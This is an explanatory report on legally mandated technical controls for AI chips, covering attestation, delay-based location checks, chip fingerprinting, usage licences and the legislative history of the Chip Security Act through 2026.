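# Mandatory built-in technical controls on AI systems: how they work and why they are adopted or resisted

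## What a mandatory built-in control is

A built-in control is a technical feature of a computer chip, an AI model or an online service that monitors, proves or limits what the system does. A mandate is a legal duty to include such a feature. A legislature writes the rule, a manufacturer builds it into a product, and the product applies it to whoever is using it, with no official present. The seat-belt interlock of the 1970s, which kept a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up, was a mandatory built-in control. The Chip Security Act applies this approach to location checks in exported AI chips, and the AI Kill Switch Act applies it to the ability to shut down an AI system.

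Most rules for AI work differently. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, puts extra duties on the developer of a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps in AI computation. The developer counts the operations and reports the total. Ansari points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that neither the EU nor the United States nor Britain has set up an independent technical means of checking such figures. If a developer under-reports, a regulator has to find out, prove it and impose a fine. A built-in control with the same purpose would be a counter inside the chip that automatically records the total or halts the computation at the limit.

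### What changes when the device applies the rule

The standard account of this difference comes from the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. In *Code 2.0* (2006), he argues that people's behaviour is constrained by law, social norms, market prices and "architecture", meaning how the physical or digital world is built. A government can forbid fast driving with a speed limit or make it unpleasant with a speed bump. Legislatures can often use several of these constraints to achieve the same goal. To reduce the theft of car radios, a legislature could threaten thieves with life in prison, or it could make stolen radios worthless by ensuring that each one works only in the car it came with. To get more people to wear seat belts, it could fine those who don't, pay for advertisements or subsidise insurance discounts. It could also constrain drivers through the design of the car, by requiring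 an ignition lock that prevents the car from starting until the belt is fastened.

A lock obstructs an act as someone attempts it, whereas a fine comes afterwards. A lock is also what Lessig calls "self-executing", because it works without the police, prosecutors and courts that laws need to have any effect. And it works on people who don't know about it. Unlike a secret statute, which deters nobody, a locked door holds back a thief who had no idea that it was locked.

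A built-in control removes human judgment from enforcement. Lessig's example is the American nuclear missile force, which originally relied on crews in the silos to carry out a launch order. Tests showed that the crews were not wholly reliable, since each man had to decide whether to obey, and Lessig suggests that this unreliability may have been worth keeping. He makes a similar point about contracts in an earlier article, *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig 1999). A court can excuse a party who made a mistake or decline to enforce a term that offends public policy, while software applies the agreement as written. Lessig calls the result a private version of contract law. If a hospital's chips stop working because a permission has lapsed, the hospital has no judge to appeal to at that moment. It needs an override, a lawful way to set the control aside, and it has one only if somebody thought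 of it at the design stage.

A control that is hard to disobey can still be defeated. People pick locks and break down doors, but as Lessig says, a door still constrains, "just not absolutely". For AI chips, the sensible standard depends on who is attacking. Ansari separates commercial firms that want to dodge a fee or a report, well-funded groups outside government, and states with their own semiconductor laboratories. Against firms and private groups, a control is strong enough if cheating costs more than complying. A state can probably defeat the controls on individual chips whatever the designers do, so the realistic aim is to make tampering leave traces that an inspector can find.

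Lessig had two worries about governments that regulate this way. The first is that a control may make more regulation possible than its purpose requires. A browser setting that signals "this user is a minor" is enough to keep children away from adult websites. A digital certificate giving the user's age, name and citizenship would also work, but it would make it possible to regulate a great deal else. The second worry is that a control may hide the government's role. Lessig's example is a Reagan administration rule that barred doctors in federally funded family-planning clinics from discussing abortion with patients. Many patients would have taken the silence for their doctor's own view. Similarly, if a law makes people's computers slow down, they may blame the manufacturer, and then no one is held politically accountable for the law.

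*Regulation by Software* (Grimmelmann, 2005) disagrees with Lessig's grouping of software with walls and locks, and argues that software is a separate way of regulating. It says that software works by strict rules, that its workings may be hidden, that nobody can ignore it, and that it can fail suddenly. Sudden failure matters most for AI chips, because one faulty update could stop every chip of a given type at once, whereas physical controls such as speed bumps do not all fail together.

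### Chip, firmware, model, service

The hardware in question is the AI chip, a processor (usually a graphics processing unit, or GPU) made for training and running large AI models in data centres. Training produces the model's weights, the billions of numbers that hold what the model has learned. Inference is using those weights to answer a question or carry out a task. Firmware is the low-level software, normally supplied by the manufacturer, that starts a chip and controls its basic functions.

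A control can be built into the chip itself, for example as a secret key that the factory burns into the silicon. Controls there are the hardest for an owner to reach and the slowest to change. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop new on-chip mechanisms, and that another four years would pass before enough of the chips in use contained them.

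O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that a "hardware-enabled" mechanism does not always need new circuits, because an update to firmware or drivers may be able to build on security features already in the chips. Updating firmware is quicker than adding new circuits, and in principle an update could reach chips that customers bought years ago.

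A third place to build in a control is the model itself. A developer can train it to refuse certain requests or make its output carry a mark of origin. These controls are weak once the developer publishes the weights, because nobody can recall or patch the copies, and a user can remove the mark. Lessig made the general point in 1999 that users who hold a program's source code can remove whatever the government ordered the programmers to put in.

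The last of these is the hosting service, the company that rents out chips or runs a model for its customers. It can monitor, slow down or suspend an account, and cloud companies already do all three. Ansari observes that its reach is limited. A customer can move to a provider in a laxer country, and a firm with chips on its own premises doesn't need the service.

### Attestation

A regulator hundreds of miles from a data centre needs some reason to believe what a chip reports. The usual answer is attestation, a cryptographic proof by which a chip shows its identity, and sometimes the state of its software, to a remote party. O'Gara and colleagues set out the steps:

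1. The chip generates a pair of linked keys, ideally in a dedicated security module. The public key goes to the verifier in advance and the private key stays on the chip.
2. The chip takes a measurement, such as a record of exactly which firmware it has loaded. Ideally this happens in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the processor that shields its contents even from the machine's owner.
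3. The chip uses the private key to compute a signature over the measurement.
4. The verifier checks the signature with the public key. If someone altered the measurement on the way, or if a different device produced it, the check fails.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has keys fused in at the factory and checks at start-up that its firmware carries a valid signature. But Nvidia built these features so that cloud customers could share machines safely, and Ansari cites a warning from researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, that they do not protect the chip's operation against physical attack. Attestation also covers only what the chip measures, so even a perfect record of the firmware does not show what the user is doing with the machine. It restrains people only when something else, such as a permit or the next shipment, depends on the result.

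### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Ansari sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by what they are for: seven monitor, six verify and seven enforce.

Monitoring means detecting what people use computing power for. For example, a hosting service can run software that distinguishes AI training from other work by its power draw, network traffic and processor use. Ansari reports 95% accuracy for such software across ten types of model, but only under cooperative conditions. No one has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

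Verification means confirming a claim about computing, preferably without seeing the trade secrets behind it. Attestation is the basic example. Enforcement means constraining or penalising a breach. The most extreme example is an off-switch embedded in the chip, which disables the chip unless it keeps receiving new usage licences, signed permissions that expire.

These mechanisms are at very different stages of development. Ansari grades them on a four-point scale adapted from the readiness levels engineers use for new technology.

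| Rating | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | A cloud provider suspends a customer's access |
| Near-term | Needs engineering, but no basic research | Software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its replies |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | An off-switch embedded in the chip |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear route to a product | Training that starts only once several parties have signed for it |

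The ratings are based on one author's reading of the published literature, not a survey of engineers, and secret work may be further along. The list also includes at least five administrative measures that are not built-in controls: identity checks on customers, chip registries, on-site inspection, export controls, and restrictions on chipmaking equipment. The remaining entries at the "deployable" end are mostly for monitoring and are part of the hosting service. Devices that would stop a chip from inside are still at the research stage. Ansari concludes that governments should pay for the research before they legislate, since a requirement to install something that does not exist cannot be enforced and makes the regulator look foolish.

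### Who put it there, and who can turn it off

Calling a built-in control "mandatory" can mean that the law requires the maker to install it or that the user cannot switch it off. Arguments about built-in controls often confuse these two meanings, and also confuse them with features that the maker chose to add, but an objection to one does not always apply to the others. Intel sold processors under the name Intel On Demand with some functions locked until the customer paid for them. No law required the lock, but the buyer could not simply turn it off. Congress required television sets to include the V-chip, a circuit that can block programmes by their rating, but parents decide whether to use it. Digital audio recorders had a control that was mandatory in both senses. Lessig describes how Congress made manufacturers limit the serial copies that a machine could make, and the owner could not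 switch the limit off.

A mandate still relies on inspection and fines, but it directs them at the few firms that make a product instead of the many people who use it. Lessig thought a rule for web browsers would be easy to enforce because two companies made 90% of them. AI chip production is also concentrated in a few firms. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates them. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule for those chips could leave nearly all other electronics unaffected.

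### Who is constrained

The constrained party is whoever has less freedom to act because of the control. It may be the maker, who has to redesign a product and may lose customers as a result. It may also be the operator of a data centre or a model, a user of the service, or a foreign buyer.

The same device can suit one of these parties and harm another. A location check, meaning any method of verifying where a chip is, may be good business for the chip's maker. O'Gara and colleagues reason that if the US government could see where exported chips end up, it would have less cause to extend export controls to the countries that smugglers pass through, and the maker would keep those markets. Honest buyers there could keep buying, and could prove cheaply that their chips had not moved. Monitoring would also help Nvidia enforce its terms of service against customers who link cheap gaming cards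 together to train AI, though those customers would object. The same researchers concede that owners in general have reason to fear surveillance and the leak of trade secrets.

A foreign government may object even more strongly, especially if the maker's home government can disable a chip whose location it cannot confirm. The buyer's government would see that as a backdoor, a built-in way for someone other than the owner to read from or control a device. Ansari regards this objection as fundamentally political and doubts that better engineering alone can remove it. The buyer is also exposed from the day the chip is switched on, while the seller may never benefit. O'Gara and colleagues admit that a government might need extremely high confidence in the location check before it relaxed any existing export control.

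Engineering is therefore only part of understanding a given device. The rest is what the device does and to whom, who resists it and why, and, where an earlier device met the same resistance, what changed the outcome.

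## Location checks in exported AI chips

The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides who may export them and where, but it has less control once a chip has left the country. Nvidia sells some chips directly to the firms that use them, while others pass through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, a few large distributors and a scattered network of small resellers. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does unless they know that it intends to divert the chips. A location check would let BIS or the manufacturer find out whether a chip sold to a data centre in Malaysia is still there.

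### The evidence on smuggling

Estimates of how many chips are smuggled vary widely. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024. Those chips would make up 6% of the country's inference capacity and 10% of its training capacity, though the highest estimates are 30% and 40%, respectively. Nvidia has always described the problem as much smaller. In May 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that there was "no evidence" of smuggling, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. By October 2026, the company's position had changed. In a statement quoted in Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Nvidia called the diversion found by the authorities and the press insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has.

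These claims are compatible, since Nvidia was talking about detected smuggling and the estimate is meant to include undetected smuggling too. No one can determine from records how much smuggling occurs because, as TechSpot notes, BIS has no information about where the chips are. A location check would therefore help measure smuggling even if it didn't stop any shipments.

Criminal cases show how diversion works, though not how common it is. In 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men connected with Super Micro, one of them an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. American authorities are also criminally investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia, over similar suspicions. Megaspeed says it complies with export law and will cooperate. In both cases the chips are suspected of passing through a buyer who was allowed to have them, and point-of-sale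 checks are weakest against such buyers.

### Timing a chip's reply

The main technical proposal is to time a chip's replies over a network to a landmark server, a trusted computer whose position the verifier knows. The method builds on the attestation keys that Nvidia already puts in its data-centre chips.

1. The landmark server sends the chip a challenge, a number that the chip could not have predicted.
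2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows which chip answered, and the number, which shows that the answer is not a recording.
4. The server notes how long the exchange took and works out the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

The signal has to go out and come back, so the time covers the distance twice:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

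Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away. A round trip of one millisecond puts it within 100 km. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables don't run straight, routers hold messages in queues and the chip takes time to sign its reply. A radio link is faster than fibre, at nearly 300,000 km a second, so a verifier who suspected one would have to raise the 10-millisecond limit to 1,500 km.

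A chip's owner can delay its reply to a landmark server but cannot make the reply arrive sooner than physics allows, so the timing shows only how far away the chip could be. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, call such timings one-sided evidence. If a chip answers a server in Singapore in 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,000 km of Singapore and cannot be in mainland China. If it answers in 30 milliseconds, it could be up to 3,000 km away, a range that includes Guangzhou. The chip may be in Guangzhou, or in Singapore behind a slow connection. A landmark server in Guangzhou would not help, because a smuggler could delay the reply until the chip seemed to be thousands of kilometres away. A chip can therefore prove that it is far from one place only by proving that it is near another.

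For this reason, the landmark servers have to be close to where the chips are supposed to be. The verifier also needs a policy for chips that do not respond. A chip in a crate or a warehouse cannot respond, and Avellar and Grunewald point out that a diversion between export and installation would go undetected. Chips under repair do not respond either, nor do chips that a smuggler has deliberately disconnected. The verifier can therefore only sort chips into those whose location is confirmed and those whose location is not, and somebody then has to investigate the unconfirmed ones.

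### How precise the answer is

Tim Fist, a former engineer cited by TechSpot, expects delay checks to identify the country a chip is in. Alpay and Alpay tested the idea in 2026 on GPUs rented over the internet, and their results suggest that precision depends mostly on how many landmarks there are and how close they are to the chip.

In one test, a rented GPU in Sofia measured its delay to 30 distant reference points. The smallest circle calculated from these delays had a radius of 3,168 km. The circles ruled out nine of the 11 false locations tested, but the method could not distinguish Sofia from Reykjavik. The researchers then reversed the direction and used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices, to time a B200, one of Nvidia's recent data-centre chips. Of the 169 devices that responded, one gave a physically impossible time, probably because its owner had registered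 it in the wrong place. The other 168 put the chip within 44 km of the data centre where the provider said it was. The nearest device got its answer in 0.79 milliseconds, which corresponds to 79 km. An older chip, the V100, had no device closer than about 298 km, and the method placed it within 270 km of its declared site. The B200 and V100 tests both excluded all 11 false locations.

Those figures are good enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to reliably tell Singapore from the Malaysian city across the strait, or one data centre from its neighbour. They were also measured without anyone moving a chip and trying to hide it, as the false locations were only points on a map. Alpay and Alpay claim only that their method works with a cooperative host, because a host with physical control can cut the power or refuse to run the test.

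Regulators cannot tell who is using a chip from its location, however exact. Some Chinese firms rent computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia instead of buying chips, and those chips would pass every location check. The Commerce Department has dealt with this through a separate rule, described in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Since 19 November 2026, the rule has required a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that sells more than a set amount of remote computing to companies with Chinese parents. It also requires licences for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and several other countries, with some exceptions.

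### Relays, stolen keys and fingerprints

A smuggler who wants a diverted chip to pass could leave a computer in Malaysia that forwards each challenge to the real chip in China, but the detour adds a delay that the verifier can detect. Avellar and Grunewald warn that private fibre and fast connections could shorten the delay. That would deceive a verifier who judged replies by ordinary internet speeds, though it could not cut the travel time below the physical minimum. The smuggler could also try to take over a landmark server and falsify the times. Avellar and Grunewald propose surrounding high-risk countries with many servers and registering each chip at a particular site, so that an answer from the wrong place stands out.

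The more serious attack is to extract the chip's private key. A smuggler who did this could put the key in a cheap decoy, leave the decoy in Malaysia and send the chip to China. The decoy would sign correctly and reply on time. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) name laboratory tools, such as focused ion beams and laser microscopes, that might get past Nvidia's limited protection against physical attack and read the key.

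Tee and Happel propose identifying the chip by its imperfections instead. No two chips are quite identical, and small physical differences affect how fast each part of a chip works. In their test, many parts of a GPU try to add one to a shared counter at the same time. The order in which they do so varies from chip to chip and serves as a fingerprint. The manufacturer would record fingerprints before sale, and a landmark server would later request a chip's fingerprint and compare it with the record.

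If a chip always produced the same fingerprint, its owner could save the first answer and send it again after moving the chip. Tee and Happel therefore start each race from a seed, a number that determines which threads take part and how long they wait. Each seed produces a different fingerprint on the same chip. The server has to choose a seed it has not used before, from a set too large for the owner to work through in advance.

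Tee and Happel tested the fingerprinting method on 24 rented H200 chips, using two seeds and ten runs of each. Eight runs from each set served as the factory record and two as the later check. A single run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better of two runs raised the figure to 100%. Because the sample was small, the 100% result is still consistent with a true accuracy of 98.5%. At that accuracy, each round of checks on 100,000 chips would produce 1,500 false alarms. Tee and Happel say that the method needs trials on many more chips, and that nobody yet knows whether the fingerprints survive shipping, ageing and changes in temperature.

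Timing is also a problem because each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which the server has to subtract from the total time before it can calculate a distance. If the running time varied by just 1%, the uncertainty would be 29 milliseconds, or 2,900 km. An owner who sped up the calculation, for instance by overclocking the chip, could move the chip farther away without increasing the total time.

Alpay and Alpay use a different fingerprint, a map of how long each part of the chip takes to reach each part of its memory. The map hardly changed on one GPU during six hours at full load, and it distinguished two GPUs perfectly. But those two were different products with different numbers of cores, and a smuggler's decoy would more likely be another chip of the same model. For the harder problem of distinguishing chips of the same model, Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research by others. Tee and Happel's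 24 chips were all of one model, so their test is more relevant, but nobody tried to forge a fingerprint in either experiment.

### Delay checks compared with inspections

BIS could also send someone to check a chip's location in person. Avellar and Grunewald compare methods that a government could introduce within about a year. The ratings in the table are their own judgments.

| Method | How it works | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
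|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | An auditor traces a sample of chips through invoices and shipping papers | Relatively established | Low | Low |
| On-site inspection | An inspector visits and checks serial numbers | Established | High | High |
| Fixed video cameras | An auditor watches the data centre remotely | Relatively established | Medium | Moderate, mainly at installation |
| Guided video tour | Staff carry a camera where the auditor directs | Relatively established | Medium | Moderate |
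| Random return | The owner must send a chosen chip to a nearby American embassy or office within a day or two | New | High | Moderate |
| Delay check | A landmark server times the chip's reply | New | High | Low |

Delay checks work well here because they can run constantly without anyone entering the building. They are also cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers. These estimates do not include the cost of following up on chips that fail to respond, which depends on how many there are. Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, similarly found in September 2026 that signals from the chip were the cheapest available option.

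Inspection is the traditional method, and the Super Micro indictment shows how it can go wrong. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the charges, the conspirators filled a site with dummy servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. These are allegations, but the deception they describe needs no special skill.

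A dummy server has no working chip and no key, so it could not have signed a challenge. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that inspectors have a powered-up chip identify itself cryptographically instead of trusting the sticker. Inspectors can also count chips stored in a warehouse, which delay checks miss. A random return reaches stored chips too, and may disrupt the owner less than expected. At the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, an American research centre, staff already replace about 0.45% of 1,056 GPUs each year because of faults, so they have a routine for swapping chips out. Avellar and Grunewald would run delay checks all the time and send inspectors when something looked wrong. This would help an agency with as small a staff as BIS choose which of thousands of sites to visit.

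### The Chip Security Act from 2025 to 2026

The Chip Security Act would make such checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, led the proposal in the Senate, and Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reports that eight members of both parties introduced it in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025. One of its backers, Bill Foster, is an Illinois Democrat who worked as a particle physicist and designed chips. Shortly before the bill was introduced, he told Reuters of a plan for regulators to require both tracking and a lock that would prevent unlicensed chips from starting. The bill includes only the tracking requirement.

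The early version, published by the House Select Committee on China, defined a "chip security mechanism" only broadly, as a software, firmware, hardware or physical security feature, but its operative rule required exported chips to have location verification mechanisms. Industry groups objected almost at once. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that in July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia, joined other trade bodies in asking the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the "burdensome" tracking rules and start with a full feasibility review.

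A revised draft from that summer, held by the House Rules Committee, already listed on-site audits as an acceptable mechanism. Representative Bill Huizenga, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, then proposed adding the act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence law that Congress has passed every year for half a century. The attempt failed in 2025.

In March 2026 the SIA opposed the bill again, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Foreign Affairs Committee relaxed the bill in several places and approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). Huizenga relaxed it further in June, when he offered it as an amendment to the 2026 defence bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the first two versions, and *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) contains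 the June text.

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an exported chip needs | Location verification | A reliable way to verify whether it has been diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable" | The same, but only so far as it fits the Commerce Secretary's own recommendations |
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reports to BIS when a check fails | Required | Required | Optional |
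| Study of stronger mechanisms | Due after one year | Due after two years | Due after two years |
| Requiring the stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if the Secretary finds them appropriate | Optional | Optional |

Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines, though she says she has no legal training. The changes fit her guess, since nearly all of them give manufacturers more time or the Secretary more discretion. Many summaries of the bill still describe the reporting clause as a duty. For example, The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* says that chipmakers would have to notify the government of suspected diversions. Under the June wording, they would have to do so only if the Commerce Department chose to require it in its rules.

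### What the text requires

The June amendment gives the Commerce Secretary 210 days from enactment to study the possible mechanisms and report to Congress, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to finish them. From then on, every covered chip sent abroad would need a chip security mechanism. The amendment lists several kinds:

- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the buyer has permission to keep the chips;
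- periodic written confirmations that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another firm that the Secretary trusts, provided that an American company confirming its own chips keeps continuous control of them;
- location checks by ping, using a landmark server and secure software or firmware;
- any other method that the Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that no one has diverted the chip.

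The amendment calls the written confirmations "attestations", but they are statements by a company, not cryptographic attestations by a chip. An exporter could comply with either of the first two options without changing the chip. The act would therefore require exporters to account for exported chips, but it would require a built-in control only if the Secretary chose pings. The Secretary may also set different requirements for different regions and companies.

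The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, points out a practical reason for this variety. Periodic audits suit data centres that are not connected to the internet, where a landmark server could not reach a chip. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced. If the owners know the date, they can move equipment before the auditors come. The alleged staging at the Super Micro site illustrates her concern.

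Several clauses limit the act's reach. It covers only chips designed or marketed for data centres, which leaves out gaming cards. It exempts chips inside the United States and companies, such as TSMC, that manufacture chips to other firms' designs. The Secretary can also waive the rules after concluding that they place an undue burden on American competitiveness and that ordinary export powers have failed to deal with foreign rivals, but must first give Congress 30 days' notice, with figures to support the decision.

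Under another clause, nothing in the act is to be read as directing the Secretary to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or to order physical changes to the hardware for location checks. The clause does not prohibit the Secretary from requiring a kill switch. The later study of stronger mechanisms is supposed to examine ways of preventing unauthorised use, which might reopen the question. Foreign buyers who fear a backdoor will probably want firmer wording.

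The official cost estimate is low, but it leaves out the cost of fitting chips with a location check. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more staff, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031, and that the cost to private companies would stay under $214 million a year, the legal threshold for a significant mandate. The private-sector estimate covers only the cost of answering the department's requests for information. Because no one has a right to an export licence, the budget office does not count new licence conditions as mandates.

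### Whether Nvidia thought it could be done

Nvidia's own software undermined the argument that location checks were not feasible. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets a customer monitor chips across several data centres. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia was adding a location check based on delays in communication between the chips and its servers. The check would appear first on Blackwell chips, and customers could choose whether to use it. Nvidia confirmed that the software could show which country a chip was in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

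In November 2026, Foster went further, telling *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had said to him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the story. Foster supports the bill, so his account of a private conversation is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the rest of the record. The Center for AI Safety quotes an earlier Nvidia statement that location checks in software were "technically feasible to develop", and Avellar and Grunewald note that researchers had already built a rough prototype on the H100.

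The two sides were partly talking about different things. Foster meant that Nvidia could write software to time a chip's replies, and it plainly can. Opponents such as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law argue that location checks are brittle, easy to deceive and untested at scale. They have a point, since no published test has set a well-funded smuggler against a large network of chips. But the bill requires techniques that are feasible when it becomes law, and a check that catches careless smugglers and raises costs for the others would meet that requirement. The trade associations wanted validation on a global scale before any mandate, but as the Center for AI Safety replied, it is hard to see how anyone could do that without first deploying the system.

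### The November scandal and the defence bill

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after press reports about his relationship with Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. Some reports described her as a suspected Chinese spy. He returned after 11 days with President Trump's help, and three congressional committees called him to testify.

On Monday 30 November, in the week of the hearings, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, software that would let the American government audit where the chips were. No law required this, but a neocloud that wants Nvidia's chips can't refuse. The requirement leaves a large gap because it does not apply to buyers who keep chips for their own use. According to The Standard, Nvidia also signalled that it might support limits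 on exports to American adversaries, which it had long resisted.

Senator Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on Thursday 3 December to put the Chip Security Act into the final defence bill, Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg. He also agreed to include the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's better chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Scott was the last person whose consent the sponsors needed. Eastland's unnamed sources told her that the bills had gone through with minimal changes, but the negotiators had not yet published the final text, so the June amendment is only a guide to what it contains. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, and the president had to sign it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress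 eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to accept almost anything in the bill, because he wanted the money for defence and for the war with Iran.

The bill's flexible wording probably helped it with legislators, who could vote for it without having to decide whether delay checks worked. The committee voted unanimously for a text that let exporters avoid tracking altogether, and supporters promoted the bill as prescribing no particular technology. A smuggling case in the news at the time may also have helped. *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner editorial from the period, quotes the House's China committee calling the case a "wake-up call". The flexible wording did not win over the industry, and it was not enough to get the bill into law in 2025. The SIA was still opposed in March 2026, after site audits had been in the drafts for months.

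The scandal probably weakened the opposition to the bill. It came almost eight months after the unanimous vote, so it can't explain that result, and it does not seem to have changed the bill's contents. In 2025 Nvidia had led a campaign, with White House support, that got a different chip bill, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defence package. Such removals usually happen in the final negotiations, and Nvidia entered those in 2026 with its chief executive answering senators' questions about export compliance. Foster said that the affair had increased support among his colleagues. Congress was under other pressures that autumn, including the Commerce Department's new rule and a midterm election in which many voters had turned against AI, so the scandal's effect is hard to isolate. Still, the comparison with 2025 suggests that even a carefully softened bill could have failed if Nvidia, its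 main opponent, had been in as strong a position as it was then.

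## Chips that limit their own use

A chip with only a location check will run anywhere. Bill Foster's 2025 plan included a lock that would have kept unlicensed chips from starting, but the Chip Security Act left it out. Researchers have continued to design such restrictions. The simplest is a usage licence, which allows a chip a fixed amount of work. Some other designs add a second processor that checks the chip's work against agreed rules, and others slow the chip down without stopping it.

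### Usage licences

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licence that a chip can check offline. A manufacturer could add this feature to chips already in use through a firmware update. Each licence is a small file containing one chip's identity number, an amount of permitted work and a serial number.

1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's identity number, along with any information the regulator requires about the owner and the intended use.
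2. The regulator signs a licence with its private key and sends it back. Email would do.
3. The chip checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of its firmware. It also checks that the licence is for this chip and has a higher serial number than any licence it has used before.
4. The chip records the serial number in memory that the owner cannot easily alter, and adds the allowance to a meter.
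5. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence, and it does no more computing until it has one.

O'Gara and colleagues describe a version in which a chip whose licence has expired keeps running at reduced capacity, instead of stopping completely, until the owner obtains a new licence.

Petrie would not let manufacturers decide who gets a licence, because they might approve too readily to avoid the bad publicity of refusing a customer. Manufacturers could still distribute the licences from their own servers. The regulator's private key is an obvious target, since anyone who stole it could license any chip. One safeguard is to require signatures from several regulators, or from two-thirds of an approved group.

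Petrie's meter counts clock cycles, the ticks that set the pace of a chip's work. The example licence in the paper allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last just under eight days on a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second. Every AI chip can count cycles, but the count measures how long the chip has run, not how much work it has done. O'Gara and colleagues suggest counting operations or memory transfers instead. *Resourced Authority* (2026) points out that a licence has to use a unit the hardware can measure, so it cannot grant an abstract quantity of "compute". It also proposes a fixed maximum in the chip, which no licence could exceed.

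A worked example shows why the unit matters. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of their capacity:

10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second

Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so in that time the chips perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. To stop the run at that threshold, a regulator could license each chip for 10<sup>21</sup> operations and decline to renew the licenses. The meters would reach zero after about 29 days.

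A licence that counted cycles would be much cruder. The regulator could not rely on the developer's figure of 40%, because a chip working at full capacity would complete the permitted 10<sup>21</sup> operations in under 12 days. A licence short enough to prevent a developer from exceeding that limit would also stop an honest developer after 12 days, with only 40% of the permitted operations done. Petrie accepts this because the design is meant to enable or disable chips, not to control exactly what they do.

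Even a perfect count of operations would not show which ones belonged to the same training run. A chip might use its allowance training a large model or answering customers' questions for a month. A developer with 20,000 licensed chips could also reach 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations without any chip exceeding its limit. The regulator therefore has to know how many chips each owner has and set the allowance accordingly.

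### Ways around a licence

The chip records serial numbers to stop an owner from using the same licence twice. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 has suitable secure memory, but Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence used up one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits and a working life of five years would need licences lasting at least 18 days, and a regulator who wanted to stop the chip might have to wait that long. An owner might also save up licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them. To prevent this, the regulator could refuse to grant more until it received an attestation that the chip had used its earlier licences.

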